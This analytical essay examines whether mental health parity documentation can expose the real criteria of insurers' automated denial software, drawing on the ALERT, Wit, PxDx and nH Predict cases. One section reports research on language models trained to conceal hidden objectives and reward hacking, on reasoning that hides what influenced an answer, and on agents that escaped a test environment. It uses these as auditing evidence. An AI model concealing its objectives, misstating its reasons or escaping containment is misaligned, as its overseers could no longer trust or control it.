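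EBSA also published a guidance tool that lists warning signs, ways to monitor a plan and corrections from past investigations. One warning sign is prior authorization for nearly all mental health benefits when few medical benefits in the same classification need it. According to Becker's Behavioral Health, the tool recommends that plans compare out-of-network use, waiting times and clinicians' applications to join the network. This advice covers some of the same outcomes as the 2024 rule, without that rule's obligation to act on material differences.

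The guidance also treats it as a warning sign when a plan automates authorization for medical care but handles mental health care manually, presumably because manual review is slower. That makes sense if the software mostly approves requests, but extending it to mental health care could do harm if it also denies them, as the claims processor's system did in the drug-testing case. A plan could remove the warning sign that way without anyone finding out which criteria the software applies. A regulator would need to know, for each kind of care, how many requests the software approves, denies or sends to a person.

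The Association for Behavioral Health and Wellness told Bettelheim that the new guidance gave plans a "clearer roadmap" of where the Labor Department wants to focus. But a plan that follows it still cannot be sure it complies. According to Rosanes, the law firm Epstein Becker Green pointed out that a warning sign is not an automatic violation and that documenting a response does not protect a plan from private lawsuits. Employers can reasonably want more certainty, but a guarantee based on the documents alone would protect a plan whose written account was wrong.

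### When the criterion is in a vendor's software

The plans' strongest complaint, given the enforcement record, is that the duty falls on employers who do not have the criteria. EBSA found that plans that use separate companies for medical and mental health claims rarely got a complete analysis from either company. Poor cooperation may explain part of this, but dividing the claims between two companies also makes a complete analysis difficult.

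Suppose an employer's mental health vendor uses a model to score requests for intensive outpatient therapy and sends those scoring above 0.7 to a reviewer. A different company handles medical claims and reviews home health care only when the expected cost exceeds $5,000. To compare the two limits, the employer must find out what the score predicts, who chose 0.7 and why, and how the medical company arrived at $5,000. It also needs to know how many requests each company reviewed and denied.

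The mental health vendor and the medical company can't complete this comparison because neither has the other's records. The employer may have neither set. If each company sends the employer a paragraph about its "evidence-based review process", the employer can combine the two and honestly sign the result without learning that a score exists.

A vendor may also regard the model as a trade secret. Parity law bars a private employer plan from withholding information from its members on that ground, but the plan can hardly disclose details that its vendor never gave it. A fiduciary's signature would not solve this problem unless the fiduciary could inspect the system or test its decisions.

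Employers choose their vendors and can write contracts that require access to rules, thresholds and claims data, and notice of any software change. ERIC's large members should have more bargaining power than a company with 200 workers that must accept a standard contract. Their complaint would be more persuasive if they had asked for this information and the vendor had refused. In the drug-testing case, most employers did not know there was anything to ask about.

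Vendors have reasons to leave the responsibility with employers. EBSA officials told the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General that some administrators "go to great lengths" to avoid fiduciary status, which would make them legally answerable for how they run a plan. The auditors recommended that EBSA ask Congress for authority to enforce parity law against insurers and administrators, and EBSA agreed. EBSA's earlier reports had asked for such powers, but its fourth report did not ask for more, according to Crowell & Moring.

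Becker's Behavioral Health reports that a bill Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced in June 2026 would let the Labor Department hold insurers and plan sponsors accountable for parity violations. Depending on its wording, the bill might not cover a company that only administers claims for a self-funded employer, even though such a company may control the denial software.

A better-directed duty would make the vendor document the part it controls: for each version of its software, the rules or model inputs, the thresholds, the reasons for choosing them and the results of tests on real claims. One record could serve all of the vendor's clients, whereas EBSA had to ask 30 plans about the same drug-testing rule. Each plan would still need its own comparison, because a mental health vendor's clients may use different companies for medical claims.

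## Whether a written account can show what an automated system is built to achieve

If a vendor honestly kept such a record for every version of its software, supporters of the documentation duty would expect it to contain the real criterion. Skeptics would expect it to be accurate but still leave out what the software is for. Who is right depends partly on the software, because an honest author knows much more about a fixed rule than about a trained model.

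### Inputs, target, cutoff and purpose

An automated decision that depends on a prediction has four parts. The inputs are the facts the software reads, such as a patient's diagnosis and age. The prediction target is the quantity it estimates from them, such as days in a facility or next year's medical costs. The cutoff is the estimated value at which the insurer's decision changes. The purpose is the reason someone chose that cutoff.

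Under parity law, an automated system's inputs are much like factors, and a cutoff can serve as an evidentiary standard, but the statute does not mention prediction targets or require a plan to state a purpose. A plan could therefore list diagnosis, age and past hospital stays as its factors without disclosing that its software combines them to predict cost.

A truthful author can describe a fixed rule almost completely. The rule in the drug-testing case could have been described in one sentence. A fixed rule has inputs and a condition but predicts nothing, so it has no target to disclose. The company may still not know why a former employee wrote the rule or, until someone counts the claims, how many patients it affects.

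A written account of a trained predictor can state its inputs, its target, its cutoff and the dates of its training records. It is harder to describe how the inputs combine for a particular patient, and the company may not know that its model relies on a proxy such as a ZIP code. Even the name of the target can mislead. The writer may sincerely describe a predicted "length of stay" as medical need, although past coverage decisions affected how long patients in the training records stayed.

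A language model has no fixed list of factors. A written account can include the model's version, the instructions it receives, the clinical criteria and the documents it reads. But anything in those documents could affect the recommendation, including the quality of the clinician's writing. A vendor that built its product on another company's model may also have no record of the data used to train that model.

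### An invented example

In this example with invented numbers, an insurer's model predicts that each of 1,000 patients in residential treatment will need 17 days of care. In fact, 500 need no more than 17 days, 300 need 18 to 21, and 200 need longer. The insurer cuts off 500 patients who still need care if it ends coverage at 17 days, and 200 if it ends coverage at 21 days.

Under either policy, the insurer could truthfully write that it considers diagnosis, age, severity and living situation, and uses the predicted length of stay to decide when coverage ends. Coverage for 300 patients depends on a four-day difference that this description omits.

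Disclosing the cutoff would help, but a regulator who knew only that coverage ends on day 17 would not know how many patients needed more time. The vendor could correctly report that its estimate is too low for only half of patients. It could also build the four extra days into the model by training it to predict a stay long enough for 80 percent of patients. The model would then predict 21 days for everyone, and "coverage ends on the predicted day" would describe the more generous policy. A regulator therefore needs to know exactly what the model is trained to predict, as well as the cutoff.

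Neither would establish the purpose. If patients go home when they no longer need care, ending coverage at 17 days instead of 21 saves the insurer between 1,100 and 2,000 days of care, four for each of the 200 patients with the longest needs and one to four for each of the 300. Someone may have chosen 17 to save the cost of those days, or 17 may have been the model's output and nobody thought to add a margin. The software and its effects on patients would be the same either way.

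A cutoff implies a trade-off, whatever anyone intended. Suppose 1,000 patients stay until coverage ends, whether or not they need to. Each extra day of coverage then provides needed care to some patients and pays for a wasted day for the rest. After day 17, half still need care, so stopping there is reasonable only if refusing a needed day is no worse than paying for a wasted one. After day 21, 200 still need care and 800 do not, so an insurer that stops there is treating a refused day as about four times as bad as a wasted one. A regulator could ask the insurer to state and defend its ratio. The answer would reveal more about the system's objective than a list of factors does, though it would not prove what the insurer originally intended.

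Suppose the insurer applies the 17-day cutoff to two groups of 1,000 patients, one in mental health facilities and one in medical rehabilitation. The model again predicts 17 days for everyone, but 300 of the mental health patients and 100 of the medical patients need longer. Although the written limit is the same for both groups, in operation it cuts off 30 percent of the mental health patients too early, compared with 10 percent of the medical patients.

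Ordinary outcome data could miss this difference. The insurer stops paying on day 17 in both groups, so its records would show the same limit applied at the same rate. Appeals might reveal the difference, depending on how often each group wins them. If one in ten of the patients cut off too early appealed and won, the insurer would record 30 reversals for mental health and 10 for medical care. But if mental health patients appealed and won only a third as often, perhaps because fewer of them were well enough to file, each group would have 10 reversals.

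A regulator would have to measure patients' need for care in a way that does not depend on when coverage ended. Clinicians could review a sample of charts without seeing the prediction or the insurer's decision. The insurer's records of how long patients stayed are a poor substitute, because many patients leave when payment stops and their recorded stay then matches the prediction. A model retrained on those records could appear more accurate each year.

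The table shows where a regulator might find each fact in the example.

| Fact | What would reveal it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | The model's specification, or the data file the insurer sends to it | How much each input matters |
| The target is days in a facility | The training code and a definition of the recorded outcome | Whether recorded days reflect need |
| Coverage ends at 17 days | Software settings, checked against claims | Why the insurer chose 17 |
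| The choice was meant to save money | Budgets, emails, minutes and rejected alternatives | How many patients it harmed |
| 500 patients needed more care | Independent review of charts | Whether anyone at the insurer knew |
| The errors were 300 and 100 | The same review, done for both groups | Why the model was less accurate for one group |

The last difference would not by itself violate parity law, and psychiatric stays may be harder to predict. But the plan could not explain the difference unless someone had measured it, and quoting the shared cutoff in an analysis would give nobody a reason to measure it.

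### A risk score that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial health care software whose target differed from its stated goal of predicting complex health needs. The software helped a large academic hospital choose patients for extra support, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the program and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

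The software predicted total medical spending in the following year and did not use race as an input. Black patients' annual costs averaged $1,801 less than those of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the software underestimated their needs. Among patients scored at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses than White patients (4.8 compared with 3.8). Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the difference in health disappeared. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

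The software was good at predicting costs, which was its target. Among patients with scores in the top 5 percent, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A vendor that checked predictions only against costs would have found little racial bias.

Predicting cost was standard in the industry, so the target was not a secret. Writing it down might have led a careful reader to question it. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) includes the question of whether the target is "an appropriate proxy for patient health care outcomes or needs", which would be useful to add to a comparative analysis. But a developer could sincerely have answered yes, since sicker patients do cost more on average. Obermeyer and colleagues could show how much the proxy mattered because they had the inputs, the scores, the target, and medical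 records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

The researchers also trained three new models in the same way but with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0 percent when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. A list of factors that left out the target could have described all three models.

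Human review corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random within each level of risk. That difference could easily be due to chance. A doctor's signature on a decision is therefore weak evidence that the doctor has corrected for the software's target.

After the study, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company on a target that combined cost and health. With that target, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same risk scores fell 84 percent, from 48,772 to 7,758.

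This software allocated extra help rather than denying claims, and the comparison was between races. But a model that accurately predicts paid days could similarly understate psychiatric patients' needs.

### What queries can reveal

Regulators will rarely have as much information as Obermeyer and colleagues did. They might only be able to give a model invented patients and read its predictions (black-box access). Two recent experiments suggest that such access can still reveal a good deal about trained predictors.

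In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on records from a stroke trial and made 24 copies with one deliberate flaw each. They had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, audit all 32 without telling it which ones they had altered. In eight copies, the flaw lowered the predicted risk for a particular group of patients, enough to turn a 50 percent risk into about 27 percent. GPT-6 Astra identified the group in all 24 of its runs on those copies. Across all types of flaw, it succeeded in 69 of 72 runs, and a typical run took 16 minutes.

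It also produced many false or trivial alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60 percent failed. Most of those described small irregularities that the model did contain, but Liu and Yang could find no trace of 15 percent of the 1,089. An insurer could reasonably object if a regulator acted on such a list without testing each item. Liu and Yang also wrote a script that found all 24 flaws, but they already knew which kinds to look for. The instructions to GPT-6 Astra named those kinds too, so the experiment does not show how well it would find an unexpected flaw.

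*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of a flaw that came from the training data. The researchers created hospital records in which many deaths among women farmers over 65 were missing, as if families had taken dying patients home. A model trained on these records underestimated the women's risk. With a tool for running calculations, GPT-6 Astra found the affected group in all six runs. Across the study's tests, it did as well with predictions alone as with access to the models' weights, the internal numbers set by training.

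An honest developer who did not know about the missing deaths could not have documented this flaw, but an outsider could find it by querying the model. The affected women stood out because the model's predictions for them broke the pattern it followed for everyone else. The risk score that predicted costs might not have contained such an anomaly. Queries could have shown how the score rose with past spending and diagnoses, but not that Black patients were sicker than other patients with the same score, because the software did not take race as an input and its predictions contained no independent measure of health.

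Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that how much inside access an auditor needs depends on the task. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each one's access to the inside of the audited model, number of queries and computing capacity. When the task was to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, more queries and computing capacity helped more than inside access did.

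Inside access was decisive in another task, detecting whether a developer had replaced the model's real answer with its answer to a different input. An insurer or vendor that runs the regulator's queries on its own computers could do the same, so a regulator that suspects manipulation would need more than query access.

The first of these results is no reassurance in the 17-day example, because the model predicts 17 days for both groups and the difference between its average predictions is zero. No number of queries would reveal that it was wrong about 300 patients in one group and 100 in the other.

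### Objectives hidden in language models

Training can also give a language model an objective that does not appear in its instructions. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues studied whether auditors could discover such an objective. They trained a model to exploit the way its training rewarded answers and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the objective.

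*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective. Access seems to have mattered. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send prompts and read the answers did not. One team's failure is weak evidence that prompts are never enough, and the training data may have helped as much as the weights.

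In a follow-up, Sheshadri and colleagues used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model repeatedly with different tools and could make ten guesses about the behavior in each run. Using ordinary chat, it guessed correctly in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of raw text, raised this to 58.0 percent. Tools that examined or altered the model's internal activity sometimes helped, but none did as well overall.

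The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent on the hardest. An auditor who finds nothing in a model of unknown difficulty therefore learns fairly little.

One hidden behavior was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, an AI company, and treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this in ordinary chat. When a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model wrote users who mentioned working at Anthropic, and the agent then identified the behavior in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model. Similarly, if a claims model treated one type of clinic differently, an auditor who never submitted a request from that type of clinic would see nothing unusual.

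*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct method. Researchers planted objectives in two models, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, and each objective appeared as a separate feature in the model's internal activity. But the researchers already had transcripts of the models pursuing those objectives, while a regulator would usually be looking for an objective nobody had described.

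These experiments are a reason to require vendors to keep a model's training data, instructions and old versions, as well as to describe what it does. These records can be useful even when the vendor doesn't understand what training produced.

### The reasons a model gives

A language model that drafts a denial letter also gives a reason for the denial, but an explanation written after a decision can misstate the grounds for it.

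In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested how often reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, disclose what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25 percent of these cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

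Young ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using hints such as an answer attributed to a Stanford professor or one from a supposed answer key. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young used more explicit hints and counted acknowledgments more broadly, and the model may also have changed between the tests. A second way of classifying the responses in Young's data raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 percent. These percentages depend too much on the method to estimate the rate for insurers' software.

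Acknowledgment varied by type of hint and was lowest, at 35.5 percent, when the hint was that the model had chosen a particular answer in an earlier conversation. Similarly, if an appeal file contains the insurer's first denial, the model might follow that decision but justify the result entirely on clinical grounds.

A simpler keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 10,506 answers that a hint had changed. In 55.4 percent of them, the hint was acknowledged only in the model's reasoning, and in 11.8 percent it was not acknowledged at all.

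A denial letter is like the final answer in these tests. If an insurer saves the model's reasoning text, an investigator may find a ground for denial that the letter omits. But that text is also incomplete, so an insurer should not present it to a regulator as proof of how the model decided.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) examines decisions closer to insurance approvals. Seven language models decided whether to approve loans, interview job candidates or admit students. The researchers produced two versions of each application that differed in one detail, then counted how often the decision changed. They looked for details that affected decisions but seldom appeared in the models' stated reasons.

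In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often than majority-religion applicants with the same finances. Religion was cited in only 12.4 percent of the responses in which the decision changed. In one pair, the model's reasoning treated the applicant's debt as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Google's Gemma 3 27B approved formally written applications 4.4 points more often.

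An insurer could run this sort of test on its own software. It could change the ZIP code, the clinician's profession or the polish of the notes in otherwise identical requests, and report how often the recommendation changed. Doing this would be much more informative than asking the model which factors it used. Arcuschin and colleagues also checked the method on models they had secretly instructed to be biased, and it detected 34 of the 40 biases.

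The method finds only effects that a person or another model has proposed testing. It also works less well for the central parity comparison. An auditor can change a ZIP code without changing the patient's needs, but replacing a psychiatric stay with a surgical one changes the treatment, the evidence and the likely length of stay. Comparing those decisions still requires real claims and independent judgments of need.

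### From laboratory models to insurers' software

The experiments with planted flaws and objectives did not use insurers' denial software. The researchers knew there was something to find and could tell when an auditor had found it. A regulator whose auditor finds nothing will not know whether the software was sound or the auditor missed something.

Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Liu and Yang used mostly large flaws, and the one that GPT-6 Astra missed was the smallest of its type. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training can leave recognizable traces in a model, so their hidden behaviors may be easier to detect than those that emerge more diffusely.

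Other differences make insurers' systems easier to audit. A fixed rule needs none of these techniques, and a length-of-stay model with a few dozen inputs is much easier to test than a language model that reads free text. The language models that were hardest to audit in these experiments had extra training to resist disclosure. An insurer's model could have an undocumented objective without that training.

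The tests of explanations are further from insurance work. Most used multiple-choice questions with an obvious planted hint, whereas a coverage request may contain many pages of notes and several legitimate reasons for a decision. The results show that a plausible explanation can omit an influence on a model's answer, but not how often insurers' explanations do so.

Outside investigators can have much less access to a system than researchers have in a laboratory. Goyal and colleagues describe an outside investigation after OpenAI's software agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. EBSA can use subpoenas to demand more access, but it would also need staff who knew which records and tests to ask for.

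Better access to the model would still not settle what the system is built to achieve, because an insurer's savings target may not appear in the weights or the training data.

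## How the criteria of known denial systems came to light

Savings targets have come to light in several disputes over denied care, mostly in insurers' internal emails, minutes and forecasts. Outsiders obtained those records through investigations, lawsuits, leaks and a congressional inquiry. Courts have ruled on few of these systems, so the evidence ranges from a judge's findings to untested allegations.

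### ALERT and the count of visits

United Behavioral Health, a UnitedHealth company that manages mental health coverage, screened therapy claims for years with Algorithms for Effective Reporting and Treatment (ALERT). ALERT is the most relevant known case for parity and automated denials, because regulators alleged that the screening itself violated parity law.

The Labor Department described the system in written answers to ProPublica (2024), a nonprofit news organization, which released them with answers from CMS (2024). ALERT used more than 50 algorithms to look for unusual treatment patterns. Nine could lead to a denial of outpatient care, and four flagged patients by the frequency of their visits alone. One type of alert went off after 21 mental health visits in six months. A company clinician then called the therapist to discuss the treatment. If the clinician thought the treatment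 did not meet the company's medical necessity guidelines, and the therapist would not change it, the case went to a doctoral-level reviewer who could end coverage.

The company's stated criterion was medical necessity, but it used the number of visits to decide whose treatment to examine. Treatment for a patient with fewer visits might have failed the same guidelines without anyone checking.

On August 11, 2021, the Labor Department and New York's attorney general separately sued UnitedHealth, according to the law firm Manatt's *Mental Health Parity Update*. New York's attorney general said UnitedHealth had reviewed all outpatient psychotherapy but only a handful of medical and surgical services, The Hospitalist reported. UnitedHealth settled both cases for about $15.7 million without admitting liability and agreed to stop using ALERT to limit care, according to Insurance Journal's *UnitedHealth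 Pays Restitution, Fine to Settle Charges It Illegally Denied Coverage* (2021). Part of that sum concerned a different practice, because New York had also objected to reduced payments for out-of-network therapy by psychologists and social workers, according to UnitedHealthcare's notice to patients, *NYAG and United Behavioral Health Outpatient Services Settlement Information*.

The Labor Department maintains that UnitedHealth broke the law, but no court ruled on the claim. The case is an exception to EBSA's record of not taking treatment limitations to court. The investigation behind it began around 2016. The department told ProPublica that patient and provider complaints had not prompted the investigation, but declined to say what had. Plans did not have to produce a comparative analysis until February 2021, so that requirement cannot have exposed ALERT.

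An honest comparative analysis might have exposed the practice sooner. The required list of affected benefits would have included all outpatient psychotherapy but only a few medical services, which would have looked unequal even to someone who knew nothing about the algorithms. But United Behavioral Health would first have had to classify its calls to therapists as part of a treatment limitation, and it could have described them as routine conversations about care instead.

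ProPublica reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth was still screening therapy under another name, mainly for patients in Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes. The program flagged patients who had more than 30 sessions in eight months. Public company documents revealed that the screening existed and that it flagged up to 10 percent of cases. Internal documents that the company had not meant to publish showed that it set a target of 160 reviews per employee and expected its strategy for reducing "outlier" care to contribute to savings of up to $52 million. UnitedHealth told ProPublica that it was complying with the settlement, which did not cover Medicaid plans.

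### Finance staff and clinical guidelines

*Wit v. United Behavioral Health*, a class action that began in 2014, concerned guidelines that the company's reviewers used to judge requests for mental health and addiction care. The company presented the guidelines as reflecting generally accepted standards of care. After a ten-day trial, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in March 2019 that they were narrower than those standards and that the company's financial interests had influenced them. People applied these guidelines, but software that followed them would have served the same hidden financial purpose.

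The committee that approved the guidelines included the head of the company's Affordability Department and a representative of its Finance Department. Doctors on the committee received monthly reports on whether spending on care was meeting its targets. The company also set a target for the average length of stay at each level of care.

The court's most telling example concerned the American Society of Addiction Medicine (ASAM) criteria for choosing the intensity of addiction treatment. The company considered adopting them in 2012, 2013, 2014 and 2016, and its addiction specialists recommended them each time. A senior doctor involved in the discussions testified that he never heard a clinical objection, but the Finance Department would not approve the change because it could not estimate the effect on spending. One medical director had warned colleagues that the criteria would usually lead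 the company to authorize more care.

In another example, a company committee recommended covering magnetic brain stimulation for depression only where employers paid their own claims, not where United Behavioral Health would have to pay. A company lawyer advised that this was not allowed, and a vice president responded that they would need to manage the benefit "very tightly". After parity law forced the company to remove limits on days and visits, a 2014 presentation listed continued concurrent review as its "Mitigation Strateg[y]". A comparative analysis could have described how concurrent review worked without mentioning that the company saw it as a way to offset the law's cost.

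United Behavioral Health's witnesses testified that the committee rarely discussed money and that the finance representative seldom attended. This did not persuade the court, because the members already knew the financial implications of their decisions.

Two outside accreditation organizations had approved the company's process throughout because it consulted practicing clinicians, considered evidence and revised its guidelines every year. They assessed how the company developed the guidelines but not what the guidelines required. Michael Power described this weakness in his work on auditing.

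The company had also given a state regulator a false account of its guidelines. From October 2013, Connecticut required insurers to use the ASAM criteria for addiction care or show that their own criteria were consistent with them. In 2013 and 2015, United Behavioral Health filed side-by-side comparisons in which it claimed that its guidelines covered three of the less intensive levels of residential treatment. But a consultant it hired in 2013, a co-editor of the ASAM criteria, had looked for guidelines for those levels and found none. When he asked why, a company doctor told him, incorrectly, that the company did not cover that care. The court found that the company knew its statements to Connecticut were false.

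This is the strongest evidence against relying on a company's written account. Connecticut had asked for a specific comparison with a published standard, a clearer task than most parity analyses, and the company gave a false answer. The lawsuit exposed this by bringing together the filings and the consultant's report.

The company later argued, among other things, that it used separate guidelines for sober living homes and that some patients' plans did not cover the less intensive treatment. The trial court called the company's explanations "a hodge-podge of excuses".

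Appeals narrowed the result considerably. The trial court had ordered the company to reprocess roughly 67,000 denied claims and appointed a special master to oversee it for ten years, according to the Wagner Law Group (2024). In its third opinion on the case, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reversed the judgment on denied benefits (*David Wit v. United Behavioral Health*, 2023). It held that a plan could require care to meet accepted standards without promising to cover all care that met them. It also found the class too broad, because the company might have denied some members' claims under unchallenged parts of the guidelines.

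The appeals court left the findings about financial influence in place except where they depended on the trial court's misreading of the plans. United Behavioral Health did not appeal the ruling that its guidelines conflicted with state requirements, including Connecticut's, so that ruling stands. By June 2024 the remaining proceedings were paused while the company challenged the trial court's actions since the appeal. *Wit* therefore provides good evidence of how the company chose its criteria, but it did not establish how many patients should have received coverage.

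### Cigna's bulk denials

In March 2023, ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system the insurer Cigna used to check whether a patient's diagnosis was on its list of acceptable reasons for a test or procedure. Claims that did not match went to company doctors, who could reject them in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents. Former employees also described the process to reporters.

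Patients had reason to think a doctor had considered whether their care was medically necessary, but the match between two codes had effectively decided the claim. The rule in the drug-testing case was similar, though EBSA found it through an investigation, while Cigna's system became public through a leak. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account, describing PxDx as a way to speed up payment for common, inexpensive services and pointing out that the review happened after treatment.

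The documents are good evidence that doctors did not review each claim, but they do not show how many denials were wrong. A list of matching codes could be right for most patients and still be wrong for one with an unusual reason for a test. The parity duty would not normally have required Cigna to explain such a rule for ordinary medical care. Cigna did have to give patients a reason for each denial, but it could describe a mismatch between a diagnosis and a test as a lack of medical necessity.

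### nH Predict and the Senate's documents

nH Predict is a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving a hospital, based on the experience of similar patients. It belongs to naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth's Optum division bought in 2020. In March 2023, the health news outlet STAT linked the program to coverage denials in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the public Medicare program for older Americans. Parity law does not apply to Medicare Advantage, so insurers owed regulators no comparative analysis of nH Predict.

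Two months later, the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which has subpoena power, began asking UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS for records. It had obtained more than 280,000 pages by the time its Democratic majority staff published *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). One naviHealth document appeared to predict that a patient would need 16.6 days in a nursing facility. The patient's lawyer said naviHealth denied further coverage on the 17th day.

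The subcommittee also obtained denial rates for separate types of care. UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7 percent of requests for facility care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7 percent in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities, the rate rose from 1.4 to 12.6 percent. Its denial rate for all requests barely changed, from 7.3 to 7.6 percent. The overall rate was publicly available, but the increase was not visible in it because requests for this care were a small share of the total. A regulator would have noticed the increase from outcome data only if the insurer had reported the data by type of care.

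UnitedHealthcare's internal minutes describe tests in early 2021 of a different program, which decided which requests to approve automatically and which to send to reviewers. The tests produced "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate". The minutes attribute the extra denials to reviewers finding evidence they had previously missed, and the committee tentatively approved the program the following month. That explanation could be correct, but someone outside the company would need to see the cases to tell whether the program had helped reviewers find valid reasons for denial or had made them too quick to deny.

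UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not make decisions about admission to nursing facilities, and that a presentation was wrong if it suggested otherwise. If so, the rising denial rates cannot be attributed to the program, since they cover requests for admission rather than decisions to end a stay. The dates are also hard to reconcile, because UnitedHealth has told a court that it began using nH Predict in July 2019, whereas the subcommittee said naviHealth took over this care for UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage members in 2021. The subcommittee's staff acknowledged that the figures would be troubling whether software or people had caused them.

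CVS's records are more explicit about its objectives. CVS tested a model designed to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it threatened profits by approving too many requests CVS thought should be denied. In 2022 CVS set aside a plan to require prior authorization less often, because the lost savings would be "too large to move forward". CVS told the subcommittee that its automated tools could not issue final denials. But even if people make every final decision, the company can still choose its software, and which cases to send for review, partly based on how much money denials save.

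In an email from Humana's records, a lead medical director recommended changing the wording of the company's decision templates so that Humana could better "uphold a denial on appeal". The email shows that an insurer can design the written reason for a denial to withstand a challenge. It does not prove wrongdoing, because clearer explanations can also help patients.

### What UnitedHealth had to hand over

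Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in November 2023 in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*. They allege that nH Predict effectively replaced doctors' judgment. The court dismissed several state-law claims but allowed breach-of-contract claims to continue, because UnitedHealth's coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions.

UnitedHealth resisted many of the plaintiffs' requests for records. It argued that some rested on a "faulty premise" because nH Predict was not used to decide coverage. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 9, 2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota left that dispute for later in the case and ordered UnitedHealth to produce records in seven categories within 21 days.

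| Subject | What UnitedHealth had to produce | What the court refused or limited |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | Policies and training for nursing facility claims since 2017, and documents analyzing nH Predict | Documents on compliance with accepted medical standards, and policies for facilities where nH Predict was not used |
| Development of nH Predict | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, whether its purpose was to replace doctors' decisions, and who developed it | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
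| Money | Records about buying naviHealth to handle this type of care, and projected savings | General information about revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Records of government investigations into AI and claims for this type of care | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
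| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's records on nH Predict and its members' names | Nothing |
| People involved | Staff who helped decide to end coverage for 300 potential class members, and those who trained staff to use nH Predict | Names for the whole class, which UnitedHealth said would run into the thousands |

The order gives the plaintiffs better access to evidence about the program's purpose than about how it works. They can search the development and acquisition records for a savings target, and staff evaluations for signs that employees were pressured to follow the program. Without the data and source code, they will find it harder to learn whether the program underestimates some patients' needs. A technical auditor, by contrast, would often have access to the model but not to the budget.

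Little of this material is public. Records produced in discovery normally go to the other side's lawyers, and outsiders see them only if someone files them openly or uses them at trial. The court's *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) moved the production deadline at UnitedHealth's request, which the plaintiffs did not oppose. In late May, the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the timetable for discovery and class certification. In August, the plaintiffs were still disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a new defense more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). Nearly three years after the lawsuit began, the case had produced no public finding about how nH Predict affected denials.

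### The 90 percent figure

The *Lokken* complaint is often cited for its allegation that more than 90 percent of the denials patients appealed were reversed. That figure covers only appealed denials, so it is not an error rate for all of nH Predict's estimates or all of UnitedHealth's denials.

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 100 of them, and the insurer reverses 90. Assume that every reversal corrected a mistake and every denial upheld on appeal was right. Nobody has reviewed the other 900 denials, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 9 percent, if those were all correct, to 99 percent, if they were all wrong.

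Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the overall error rate. But some patients with equally strong cases may be too sick to appeal. A reversal can also follow medical records the first reviewer never saw, in which case the original decision may have been reasonable given the information available.

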